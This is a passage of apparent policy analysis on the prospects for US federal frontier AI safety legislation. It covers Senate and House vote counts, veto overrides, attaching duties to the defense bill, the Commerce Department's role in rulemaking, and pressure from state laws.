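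Senate Democrats need four Republicans to end debate. Hawley and Kennedy have their own safety bills, and Thune has spent months working on one. Finding a fourth Republican to support a law on testing and shutdown looks realistic. Getting enough support for a limit on self-improvement would be much harder.

Overriding a veto would take the votes of 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. The 99–1 vote in 2025 to keep state AI laws shows that Republican senators will sometimes reject what the technology industry wants, but overruling a president of their own party would be harder.

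Congress could instead attach safety requirements to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defense bill. In November, members of both parties were trying to add limits on chip exports to this year's version. When Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, Congress overrode him within ten days. Such a long bill could include a short list of duties, though probably not a new regulator.

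Even if Congress overrode a veto, most of these bills would have Trump's Commerce Department write the rules, license the verifiers and decide when to halt a model, at least until January 2029. Bullock notes that Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety. An unwilling department could miss its deadlines or approve weak standards, so a Congress that expects to override a veto should put the most important duties in the statute, with fixed dates.

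The states may also put pressure on Washington. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Each new state law on frontier AI would give companies another reason to want a single national standard, and might make them more willing to accept a strict one.
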